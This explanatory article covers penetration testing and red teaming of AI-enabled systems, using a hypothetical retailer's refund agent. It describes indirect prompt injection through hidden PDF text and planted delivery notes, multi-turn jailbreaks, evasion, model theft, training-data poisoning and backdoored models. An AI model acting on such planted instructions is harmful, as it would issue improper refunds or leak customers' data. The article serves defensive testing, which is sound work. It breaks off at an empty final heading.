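# Penetration testing of AI-enabled systems: how expert testers and automated fuzzers work together, and what a credible assessment covers

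## What do penetration testing, red teaming and fuzzing mean when the target uses machine learning?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find out what a criminal could do to it. Many of the systems that organisations now want tested contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a developer wrote. These are called AI-enabled systems, and the model is one part of them, alongside data stores, tools, interfaces and access controls. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) adds the condition that the model must affect outcomes that matter to the operator. A shop's system would meet this condition if its model decided on refunds, but not if the model only tidied internal sales charts.

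### The three activities

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a defined system, within a fixed scope and time, to find and demonstrate exploitable weaknesses. A scanner can list outdated software, but a tester has to show that an attacker could use some of it, and what they could achieve by doing so. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several official definitions. The fullest adds that most tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The purpose of the test is to establish what an attacker with a given level of access can do to the system.

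In a red-team exercise, the organisation names a harmful goal, such as stealing its customer database, and a team tries to reach it by any permitted route, as a real adversary would. The team might exploit a software flaw or persuade a switchboard operator to help. NIST's *red team exercise* entry accordingly places the target at the level of missions and business processes, and NIST's *red team* entry says that the team should also show what works for the defenders. The exercise tells an organisation whether a determined adversary could reach the goal, but it is a poor way to compile a list of weaknesses, because a team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others.

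A fuzzer is a program that generates many varied inputs, runs them against a target and records those that appear to cause a failure. It can find failures caused by inputs that nobody would think to type. The method got its name after a stormy night at the end of the 1980s, when noise on a dial-up line kept crashing programs that a member of Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin was trying to use. Miller, Fredriksen and So then deliberately fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities, and crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of those they tried on each version of the system (*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, 1989; published in *Communications of the ACM*, December 1990).

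### What people mean by "AI red teaming"

"AI red teaming" doesn't always mean a red-team exercise. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the term from Cold War military simulations to cybersecurity and then AI, where its meaning changed. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of attendees signed up to "red-team" eight language models. They mainly typed prompts to try to get a wrong answer to a sum or a fake credit card number. CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to a simulated break-in.

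Official definitions of AI red teaming differ. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. This is very different from simulating an adversary who arrives unannounced. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses nearly the same wording and counts discriminatory outputs and potential misuse among the flaws. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, defines the term as third-party safety and security evaluation.

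Vendors define these terms differently. HackerOne's product page, *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, offers a penetration test for technical vulnerabilities such as prompt injection and data leakage, and a separate "AI red teaming" service for bias, harmful outputs and breaches of guidelines. However, the larger version of the penetration test also lists "AI safety considerations". Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes AI red teaming as emulating real attacks on whole systems, which is much closer to the older sense of the term. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that automated methods have blurred the term into safety benchmarking, where a program runs a fixed set of prompts and counts the bad answers.

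By itself, a certificate that a product "has passed AI red teaming" gives a buyer very little information. The buyer also has to ask what the testers attacked, what they were trying to achieve, and whether anyone examined the software around the model.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation that are routine for security testers. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial testers do, but such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues argue that the two fields should merge because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whichever team is responsible for it. They also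 present the opposing argument that AI differs in kind from other software, and that forcing it into cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing quickly. That concern has some force for a model that runs on its own, but the case for merging looks much stronger when the model is connected to a payment system.

### Predictive models, generative models and agents

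How a tester attacks a model depends on what the model produces. A predictive model sorts or scores its input, for example by flagging a transaction as probably fraudulent or identifying a stop sign in a photograph. The characteristic attack is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input until the model gets it wrong. A card thief might split one large purchase into several small ones until the fraud score drops below the alarm threshold. The tester usually knows the right answer in advance, so errors are easy to spot. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards, also calls for testing whether an attacker could steal a predictive model or tamper with its training.

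A generative model produces text, images or sound. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on language models are written in ordinary language, whereas the classic attacks on predictive models made small numerical changes to an input. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model does this by making tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, so harmful text can trigger a fraudulent bank transfer.

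### A support agent, followed through one request

For example, an online retailer might use an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads documents that customers upload and retrieves company records, which means that software fetches stored documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The agent can also issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken, attaches the receipt as a PDF and asks for a refund.

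| Step | What happens | Where untrusted text enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer logs in, types a message and uploads the PDF. | The message and the PDF both come from outside. |
| 2 | A parser extracts the text from the PDF. | The parser may pick up text that a human reader of the page would never see. |
| 3 | Application code builds the prompt from the retailer's instructions, the message and the extracted text. | Trusted and untrusted text now sit in one string. |
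| 4 | The model requests a search. Software fetches the order record and the refund policy and adds them to the prompt. | Delivery notes and old ticket comments in the records may hold words that outsiders wrote. |
| 5 | The model makes a tool call: refund £40 on this order. | Any text from steps 1 to 4 may have influenced the call. |
| 6 | The refund service checks the call against its rules and pays. | No new text enters, but the call itself deserves suspicion. |
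| 7 | The service's response goes into the prompt, and the model writes back to the customer. | A response may carry outside text, such as a courier's note. |

The uploaded PDF is the obvious place to look. Step 4 is easier to miss because the records belong to the company and seem safe, even though customers may have written some of the text in them. A customer who could type "leave with neighbour" into a delivery note last month could also have typed malicious text there.

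### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. In the retailer's case, a customer who uses the chat box to talk the agent into an undeserved refund has used direct injection. If a marketplace seller hides instructions in an invoice and an innocent customer uploads it, the injection is indirect. OWASP notes that the attacker in an indirect injection is typically not the person using the system. A fraudster who uploads his own doctored receipt is an exception, but the injection is still indirect because the text arrives in a document.

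Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which passes the user's text to the database separately so that the database never reads it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent exists for language models. His example is a recruiter's screening tool that processes a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data.

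He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone without authority tricks a program that has it into misusing it. The seller with the doctored invoice gets the agent to pay a refund, which the agent is allowed to do, so the seller doesn't need to steal a password or touch the refund service.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues are slightly less pessimistic about a fix. They cite two research projects, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, that try to restore an order of authority among the parts of a prompt. They conclude that separation is possible but fragile, and hard to verify once a task runs over several steps. On either view, testers still need to try each entry point in the table separately.

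### The same input, different outputs

Miller's group could save the string that crashed a program and expect it to crash the program again. An attack on a language model may work once and fail minutes later, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software around it often picks among them partly at random. The wording of the prompt, the order of retrieved records and the contents of the agent's memory can also change the result.

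A small test can easily miss an attack that is likely to succeed if repeated often enough. Suppose each attempt to use a doctored receipt has a 1 in 50 chance of winning an improper refund. A tester who tries it ten times will see nothing wrong with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. A fraudster who submits it 200 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody blocks the account.

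Testers therefore need to repeat each attack and report how often it worked. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for the number of trials, the success rate and the conditions, including the model's version and the permissions on its tools. OWASP also asks for rates instead of a single pass or fail. Practice may lag behind these recommendations. *AVISE* (2026), a paper that presents a framework for testing AI systems, cites an earlier finding that most security-testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event.

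### Failures of meaning

Every tester needs an oracle, which is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Miller's oracle was very simple. A program failed if it crashed or hung, but according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* page, it did not otherwise have to respond sensibly. Because the rule was so simple, the group could automate nearly everything.

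A crash-based oracle would miss almost all the failures that matter in the support agent. When the agent pays the wrong person, no process crashes. The logs show a normal tool call, the refund is under the limit, and the customer gets a polite message. To detect the failure, a tester or an automated check has to compare the refund with the refund policy and the facts of the order. The crash-based oracle is still useful for conventional failures, such as a malformed PDF crashing the parser in step 2.

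The opposite error is to report every silly output as a security hole. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a behavioural failure as a penetration only if an attacker has a feasible path to it under a stated threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what access he has) and the behaviour defeats one of the system's objectives. A retailer whose agent misstates the returns deadline without an attacker's involvement has a quality problem. If a planted delivery note makes the agent misstate it to everyone who asks, the retailer may well have been attacked, but this counts as a penetration only if keeping customers correctly informed was one of the system's objectives. The retailer therefore has to write those objectives down before the test starts.

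### Fixes that only lower the rate

A developer can often repair a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code, and the tester can then rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that conventional systems can have the same problem. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch either, so the industry blocks known exploits and makes attacks harder.

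For the support agent, retraining the model or rewording its instructions might cut the success rate of a doctored receipt from 30% to 3%, which is a real improvement, but the attack would still sometimes work. Blocking known phrases helps less than it appears to because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways, as David C notes. When retesting, testers have to measure the success rate again with new wordings as well as the old ones.

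Some fixes in an AI-enabled system are fully effective, and they tend to be outside the model. If the refund service enforces the £100 limit in ordinary code, it will reject a £5,000 refund whatever an attacker persuades the model to do. If the limit exists only in the model's instructions, it does not count as enforced against injection under OWASP's guidance. A tester would therefore want to establish early on where the limit is enforced. A limit on each refund also won't prevent fifty refunds of £99 unless the service also limits repeated refunds.

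## What must the test cover, and what may it touch?

The £100 refund limit is one control in one part of the retailer's support agent. Confirming that the refund service enforces it doesn't show whether the PDF parser, the store of company records or the keys that let the agent call other software are secure. Before the test starts, the retailer and the testers have to list these parts and agree which ones the testers may attack. OWASP's AI Exchange, which publishes guidance on AI security, offers a starting list of four layers for agents and five for systems that retrieve documents.

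### The four layers of an agent

In the reasoning layer, the model processes its prompt and selects an action. A tester could play a customer whose refund claim the agent has refused, and spend ten messages presenting the refund first as a goodwill gesture, then as something a colleague already promised. The AI Exchange calls for testing long conversations like this separately from single-message attacks, because a model that resists all of those may still comply late in a session. If the agent agrees to the refund, the retailer can't rely on the model's refusals as a control. The amount of money at risk is still unknown, because it depends on what the refund service will accept.

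The tool execution layer covers the calls themselves. The tester bypasses the model and sends the refund service a handmade request, such as one to refund someone else's order. If the service pays, anyone who can steer the model can collect refunds on other people's orders.

The infrastructure layer holds the gateways, credentials, keys and logs. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs. On the support agent, a tester would obtain an improper refund and then look for its record. The AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* suggests recording details such as the tool's name, the arguments, the identity behind the call and whether a human approved it. If the record is missing or wrong, the retailer could lose money for months without finding out how. Tests of this layer should also cover conventional flaws, because a server that offers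 tools to a model may be open to SQL injection like any other web software.

The last layer is communication between agents. The retailer has only one agent, so the test report should record that this layer doesn't exist. If the retailer added a second agent to read courier reports and send delivery updates to the support agent, a tester would forge an update saying that a parcel was lost. A payout would show that the support agent accepts any message in the right format, so an attacker who can write to that channel doesn't need to manipulate either model.

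The AI Exchange ranks an agent's failures by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A single improper refund of £40 is minor, but a planted note that stays in the records and triggers the same refund in every session that retrieves the note is much more serious.

### The five layers of retrieval

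Retrieval has its own layers because documents pass through a lot of software before the model receives them. Typically, a program splits each document into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in an index. A search then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The AI Exchange's five layers cover a passage's path from the original file to the finished answer.

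| Layer | A test on the support agent | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Upload a malformed PDF through the page that customers use. | The parser crashes, or an attacker may be able to run code on the retailer's server. |
| Indexing | Delete an old refund policy, then search for it. | The index or a cache kept a copy, so the agent may pay claims under rules that no longer apply. |
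| Retrieval | Log in as one test customer and query the index for another's orders. | Customers may be able to read each other's data. |
| Prompt assembly | Add a delivery note with a forged label that gives its source as company policy. | Anyone who can write a delivery note can pass off their own words as the retailer's rules. |
| Output | Plant a note containing a link and some formatting code, then ask about the order. | An attacker's content can reach the browser of a customer or a member of staff. |

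A retrieval test can easily give a false pass. If a tester plants an instruction in a delivery note, asks the agent about the order and sees nothing unusual, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the search may never have returned the note. The AI Exchange therefore splits the test in two. The tester sends a marked document through the real ingestion process and confirms that a search returns it, and only then checks whether the model acts on it. Pasting the text into the prompt would skip the parser, the index and any filters.

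The AI Exchange also recommends that testers plant text through channels a real attacker could use, such as a ticket comment or an upload. They should not always put it in the document most likely to rank first, because software that reorders search results can bring up unexpected passages.

In another test, which doesn't involve the model, the tester takes a copy of the index, as a thief with a stolen backup might, and tries to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings. If this works, the retailer has to protect the index as carefully as the customer records.

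### Why testers go around the model

Several of these tests bypass the model and attack an access control directly, because a refusal in the chat window doesn't show whether the control works. If a tester asks for another customer's address and the model refuses, the index may still have returned the address to the model. The AI Exchange counts this as a failure even if the model never repeats the address, because the data has already crossed the boundary that was supposed to contain it.

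Testing the service directly also gives a clearer answer, because ordinary code that rejects a request today should reject it tomorrow. Ten refusals from a model are much weaker evidence, and the retailer might replace the model next month. When an attack through the chat window succeeds, the direct test helps locate the fault, so the retailer can repair the service instead of rewording the model's instructions, which might not stop the attack.

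However, direct tests can't replace attacks through the model, so a tester has to try both. If an attacker talks the agent into refunding £40 for a kettle that arrived intact, the retailer loses the money even though every access control worked correctly.

### Evasion, theft and poisoning of predictive models

Suppose the retailer also uses a predictive model to score card payments for fraud. To test for evasion, the tester starts with an input x that the model handles correctly and searches for an altered version x′ that the model gets wrong, while keeping the distance between x and x′ below some limit ε. For photographs, the distance is often a mathematical norm. L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a list of numbers.

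These norms aren't very useful for card payments. A thief can choose the amount and time of a purchase but can't change which bank issued the card, so a list of what the thief controls is a better limit than a number. The AI Exchange allows limits of this kind and asks the tester to decide what counts as a feasible input before searching for one.

The search can take four forms:

- In a perfect-knowledge attack, the tester uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes will mislead it. This is relevant only if a real attacker could get the parameters.
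- In a zero-knowledge attack, the tester sees only the model's outputs and adjusts the input after each one.
- In a transfer attack, the tester finds or trains a substitute model that does a similar task, works out misleading inputs on the substitute, and tries them on the target.
- In a heuristic attack, the tester uses knowledge of the subject to guess what might work, for example by checking whether the model takes a red balloon for a stop sign.

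The tester can stop at the first feasible input that would cause unacceptable harm, or once the search has taken more effort than the relevant attacker would spend. The AI Exchange gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the perfect-knowledge attack because an outsider is very unlikely to steal the model's parameters. A zero-knowledge attack finds only inputs that are infeasible or harmless. But a database of horse photographs with ages is available, and the likely attackers include a machine-learning expert with several days to spend. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on the database, looks for images that mislead it, and finds that some also fool the target. One of these would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails, although it would have passed if the tester had stopped after the zero-knowledge attack.

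The horse example also shows why model theft matters to a retailer that has no plans to sell its fraud model. A thief who sends enough payments and records the results may be able to train a copy, then practise on it without setting off any alarms. The tester tries to build a copy too, and records how closely it agrees with the original and how many queries went through before anyone noticed or blocked them. An interface that returns an exact fraud score reveals more per query than one that only accepts or declines.

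In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data the model learns from. If the retailer retrains its fraud model every month on payments that nobody disputed, a gang could make many small, honest purchases in a distinctive pattern and later use that pattern for fraud. A tester would add such purchases to a copy of the training data, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. If the poisoned model lets through fraud that the clean one catches, outsiders can influence what the retailer's model learns. This test needs an isolated copy because a poisoned production model would keep approving fraudulent payments after the testers left.

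OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* notes that ordinary developers can often work with invented data, but a model has to learn from real data, which is typically sensitive. The development environment therefore needs the protection an organisation would normally give only to its live system. A test that leaves it out may miss the retailer's largest collection of customer data.

### Model files and libraries

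Few organisations build a model from scratch. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, describes a typical case in which a mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model and trains it further to detect fraud. The company depends on the original model's developer, the site that hosts the model and the software libraries that run it, and an attacker could compromise any of them.

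Some of the checks are routine, such as comparing a model file's checksum or signature with the publisher's, scanning the file for malicious code, and looking up the libraries' versions in lists of known vulnerabilities. All three appear in *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's condensed version of OWASP's AI Testing Guide for use by AI agents. A checksum mismatch on the retailer's fraud model would mean the file is not the one the publisher released. Sotiropoulos also describes a machine-learning bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations that went into a system.

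None of these checks would reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel argue that backdoored models are nearly invisible to code review, static analysis and component inventories, because the malicious behaviour is a statistical pattern rather than code. Their publisher, Trend Micro, sells security products, but the reasoning seems sound. A checksum proves that the retailer received the file the model's publisher released, but that file may contain the backdoor. Testers can try suspected triggers but not every possible one, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. An inventory is most useful later, when someone discovers a bad model and the retailer needs to know whether it uses that model.

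### The 32 tests in OWASP's guide

Testers can use the AI Exchange's layers to decide where to look. OWASP's AI Testing Guide, a separate project that released version 1 in November 2025, catalogues individual tests. OWASP's repository for the guide lists files for 32 tests in four categories.

| Category | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on an agent's behaviour |
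| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, robustness to new data |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, model theft during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, dataset diversity, consent |

The number of tests needs checking because mastepanoski's version gives a total of 44, although the ranges of test numbers it lists also add up to 32. A buyer who is offered "all 44 OWASP tests" should ask what the other 12 are.

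Hacker Noob Tips, a security blog that reviewed the release, quotes the guide's principle that security is not sufficient and that trustworthiness is the real objective. Many of the tests reflect this by covering biased content, hallucinations, users' over-reliance on AI and whether a system can explain its outputs. These are reasonable things to test, but most don't need an attacker, so a firm could run a good number of the 32 tests without doing any penetration testing.

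A buyer who orders tests from only one category can also miss relevant tests in another. Model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, is listed under application, not model. Tests for poisoning are split between model and infrastructure. None of the 32 titles mentions communication between agents, which is one of the AI Exchange's four layers, so a retailer with several agents would need to add tests for it. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, and a later section covers how it revises such documents.

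IMDA, the Singapore government agency for media and technology, recommends testing a language-model application's outputs first and then its components. This order suits a team that wants to trace visible failures to their causes. A penetration tester would probably start with the list of components, since a broken access control in the index may never show up in an output.

### Untested areas count as findings

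No client pays for every test on every layer. The AI Exchange asks testers to agree in advance on minimum coverage, including which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also requires them to report anything they didn't test as a finding.

If the retailer's testers run out of time before they reach the delivery notes, an ordinary report would list the flaws they found and might never mention the notes. A manager who reads it six months later would assume that the notes were fine. Under the AI Exchange's rule, the testers record in the report that outsiders can write text into delivery notes, that the agent retrieves this text, and that nobody has tested it. Someone at the retailer then has to accept the risk or pay for the test.

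The rule works better if each entry names an untested part of this particular system and the reason for leaving it out. Otherwise, testers could attach a long standard list of everything they didn't do, which the client would ignore. "The fraud model retrains monthly on undisputed payments, and we had no copy of the training process to test" describes a problem the retailer can fix before the next test, while "Training data poisoning not tested" gives it little to act on. Any count of findings should also separate gaps from demonstrated flaws, because a firm that skipped half the system could otherwise appear to have found more than one that tested all of it.

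### What testing firms report finding

CyberCX (2026), an Australian and New Zealand testing firm that is part of Accenture, reported that half of its penetration tests of AI applications in 2025 produced at least one severe finding. It described this as almost double the rate for web applications, which Shadow AI Watch gives as 26%.

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests by the firm Cobalt. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and language-model tests as high risk, compared with 12% of findings in all tests. According to Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, this ratio has held for two years.

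CyberCX counts tests that contain a severe finding, while Cobalt reports the share of findings that are high risk. That share can be misleading because it also depends on how many minor flaws testers report. If tests of a web application and an AI system each find 3 serious flaws, but the web test also finds 22 trivial ones and the AI test finds 7, the high-risk share is 12% for the web application and 30% for the AI system. Cobalt's figure may partly reflect testers' decades of practice at listing minor faults in websites.

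Firms also differ in what they record as a finding. In *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (2026), Lagonsin reported that a third vendor, BreachLock, drew on 531,770 findings from 4,970 tests, or about 107 per test. CyberCX had 70,000 findings from 7,500 engagements, or about 9 per engagement. BreachLock's clients are unlikely to be twelve times as insecure, so the firms are almost certainly counting differently. BreachLock, too, names AI applications among the main areas of exposure.

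CyberCX's measure is easier to interpret, but its press release doesn't give the number of AI tests. If 10 out of 20 had severe findings, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. If it were 100 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 43% to 57%. CyberCX also found severe problems in 77% of its social engineering tests, in which testers try to trick staff, which is a higher rate than for its AI tests.

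Both firms' figures support the claim that professional testers often find serious flaws in AI-enabled systems. They don't show what share of all such systems have severe flaws, because the firms are reporting on their own clients, and organisations that pay for an AI test may be more careful than average or may already suspect a problem. Both firms also sell the tests that their figures make look necessary.

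Cobalt's data on repairs may be more worrying, as clients had fixed only 38% of high-risk findings in AI tests, up from 21% a year earlier, whereas the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings overall. Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, told Lagonsin, in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026), that the main reason is flaws in the language models, which clients often can't fix directly. This is plausible for prompt injection, but his advice includes blocking models' access to data, which a client can do without waiting for the model's maker to fix anything. AI tests may also be more recent on average, which would have given clients less time to act on them and would explain part of the gap.

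### Who has to give permission

The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers and their tools may do, touch and keep. They begin with which systems the retailer has the authority to let testers attack. It can authorise attacks on its own refund service, but not on the systems of the courier whose notes appear in the records or the bank that pays the refunds. If it rents a language model that runs on another company's servers, it can't authorise attacks on those servers either.

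The agreement should therefore name each outside party and record either its consent or the terms under which it already allows testing. Testers who skip this step may be breaking the law. The model provider may also treat their prompts as abuse and suspend the account, which could take the retailer's customer support offline.

### Production or a copy

An attack on the live system shows what would really happen, but it can pay out real money and disturb customers. A copy is safer but may not behave the same way. The AI Exchange asks testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the whole system so that the test includes its filters.

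Small differences between the copy and the production system can make the results misleading. If the copy's refund service is a stand-in that approves every request, a successful £5,000 refund is not evidence that the real service would approve it. If the copy lacks the production system's limit on messages per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts will look more practical than it is. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test on a copy, then confirm a few important results in production with test accounts, small sums and a member of the retailer's staff watching.

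The agreement must also cover cleanup. A planted document can remain in the index or a cache after someone deletes the original, as the indexing test in the table may have shown. Testers should list everything they plant and search for each item again after removing it.

### Personal data

Testers can check whether one customer can read another's records without using real customer data. They can create two accounts, fill one with invented orders and try to read those orders from the other. If a real person's data appears anyway, they have already shown that the access control failed. They should then save just enough evidence to prove it and stop, because reading another hundred records would greatly increase the harm without adding much to the finding.

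Testers increasingly use a language model to write attacks or judge the responses. If that model runs on another company's servers, any address leaked in a response also goes to that company. The rules of engagement should specify which services may receive the system's output, how long testers may keep transcripts, and who deletes them.

### Stop conditions and limits on tools

Stop conditions are events that require the testers to halt and call a named person. For the support agent, they might include a payment to a real customer, the appearance of real personal data, a slowdown in customer service, or any contact with a system not on the agreed list.

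A human tester who gets an improper refund will normally notice and pause, but an automated tool may keep going. If a tool sends ten refund requests a second and 1 in 50 succeeds, as with the doctored receipt earlier, the retailer would lose £72,000 in an hour at £100 per refund. The agreement should therefore cap the tool's request rate, its total requests and the money it can move, and specify who can switch it off.

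These caps need the same treatment as the refund limit. An automated attacker might ignore or misread a prompt instruction to stay within scope. A firewall that blocks every address except the test system's works regardless of what the attacker generates. Before they start, testers should confirm that the firewall blocks an attempt to reach a harmless outside address they control.

A mistake in the firewall's settings could still let a tool reach a company that has nothing to do with the test. Developers face the same danger when they test how well a model can attack other systems. A testing firm therefore needs to review its tools' network logs during a test as well as at the end, and its rules of engagement should specify who will tell an outside organisation if a tool reaches it.

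## How do human testers work through an AI-enabled system?

Once the retailer has signed the rules of engagement, the testers can start work on the support agent. Published methods broadly agree on the order. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has 15 steps, from deciding to set up a team to following up on repairs. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a newer manual with eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes phases that run from planning through mapping and exploitation to repair. Testers can't learn from a list of steps which of the many possible attacks are worth their time, so most of the skill lies in choosing. Suppose the retailer has paid for two testers for two weeks.

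### Studying the design

The testers begin by tracing where the model's output goes. Japan AISI asks for system and network diagrams at this point, so the testers can tell whether someone who controls the output could use it to attack the rest of the system. Text that only appears on a customer's screen can mislead that customer, but if other software runs the text as a database query or a program, an attacker may be able to reach much more of the system.

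The guide also recommends collecting the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the rate limits, the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the permissions of each plug-in and the results of earlier tests. The support agent's permissions include one it has never needed. It calls the refund service through an account that can also choose which bank account receives the money. Human staff need this option when a customer's card has expired, and the developers gave the agent the same permissions because it was quicker.

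A scanner wouldn't flag an unnecessary permission that works as the developers configured it, so the tester has to notice that the task doesn't require it. The testers keep dated copies of the diagram, permissions and version numbers so that later readers know which system they tested.

### Choosing the attacker's goals

Next, the testers list what an attacker might want and where they could insert text. The retailer's main assets are its refund money, its customers' order histories, its keys and its ability to keep answering customers. Untrusted text can arrive by five routes, from the chat box to couriers' messages. Four assets and five routes make 20 combinations, too many to examine closely in two weeks.

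The testers rank possible attacks by asking who would have a reason to attempt them. A marketplace seller can put text in hundreds of invoices and would profit from stolen refunds, so that attack ranks near the top, well above a bored customer trying to make the agent swear. Japan AISI advises bringing in people who know the business. A fraud analyst at the retailer, for example, might tell the testers that nobody closely checks claims under £50.

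Writing each goal as a claim that the test could prove, such as "a seller can have a customer's refund paid into the seller's own bank account", helps testers tell when they have succeeded. A goal like "test the agent for prompt injection" doesn't define success. Testers also write down the combinations they leave out, which the report will list as gaps.

### Checking the controls in normal use

Before attacking the system, the testers use it as honest customers would. They ask for a £40 refund that the policy allows, a £140 refund that the system should refer to a member of staff, and an update on a late parcel. OWASP recommends this because a tester who skips it can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

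If the agent pays the £140 to a customer who just asks for it, the retailer has an ordinary bug, and a better injection filter won't fix it. The honest requests also show whether the agent is useful. An agent that refuses nearly every refund will resist nearly every attack on the refund money, but the retailer wouldn't want to use it. The testers need to pick requests that resemble the agent's real work. They save each request with the reply, tool calls and log entries so they can compare results after a repair.

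### Probing each input

OWASP suggests starting with a collection of known attacks, then tailoring them to the system's data and tools. With a stock attack, testers might check whether the system gives instructions for making a weapon, but they would learn little about whether a seller can steal a refund.

As with the planted delivery note, the tester first confirms that hidden text in the PDF reaches the model, then tests whether the model follows it. She starts with a harmless line that a human reader can't see, moves on to a false statement about the order, and finally tries an instruction.

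Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a very similar test on a real retailer. Customers uploaded a picture of a receipt, and an AI application either paid the refund or sent the claim for manual review. Kroll's testers overlaid text on an invoice image and got the application to approve the refund immediately. Kroll, which sells such tests, doesn't give the number of attempts, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

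OWASP notes that when an attack aims to trigger an action, checks on the software that carries out the action usually work better than scanning the model's words. The agent might write "I'm sorry, I can't do that" after it has already called the refund service, so the tester has to check the payment records as well as the chat.

Some failures don't need malicious text. OWASP asks testers to try tool errors and half-finished tasks. If the refund service pays but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. A customer who could cause this failure at will could double any refund. Testers can also target the people who approve larger refunds. OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency or fatigue leads them to approve a bad request. If the rules of engagement allow it, the testers might send a clerk 30 legitimate claims and then a fraudulent one.

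For every attempt, the testers log the exact input, the time, the model version and the tool calls, along with any changes to the order and payment records. They log failed attempts too, because an attack that fails today may work after an update.

### Why long conversations need separate tests

A language model typically has no memory of a conversation except the text in its prompt. At each turn, the software resends the earlier messages with the new one. By the tenth message, the customer has written much of the prompt, and the rest includes the agent's earlier replies.

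An attacker can use those replies. NeuralTrust describes its Echo Chamber technique, in which the attacker keeps getting the model to refer to its previous answers until its safety restraints weaken. A customer could get the support agent to agree that broken goods deserve a quick solution, then that the policy allows exceptions, and later cite both statements as promises. A filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

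Long conversations are also much harder to cover. With just five possible messages at each of ten turns, there are 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, possible conversations. A human tester reads each reply and decides whether to press the point, change the subject or start again. This makes the search manageable but leaves most possible conversations untested.

The testers also have to keep different records. They save the whole conversation and note the turn at which the attack succeeded. They start each attempt in a fresh session, since text left over from one attack could help the next. They also have to decide what counts as an attempt. If one conversation in 20 succeeds and each has ten messages, the attack success rate is 5% per conversation but 0.5% per message, and the lower figure would falsely reassure the retailer.

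### How a harmless failure becomes a theft

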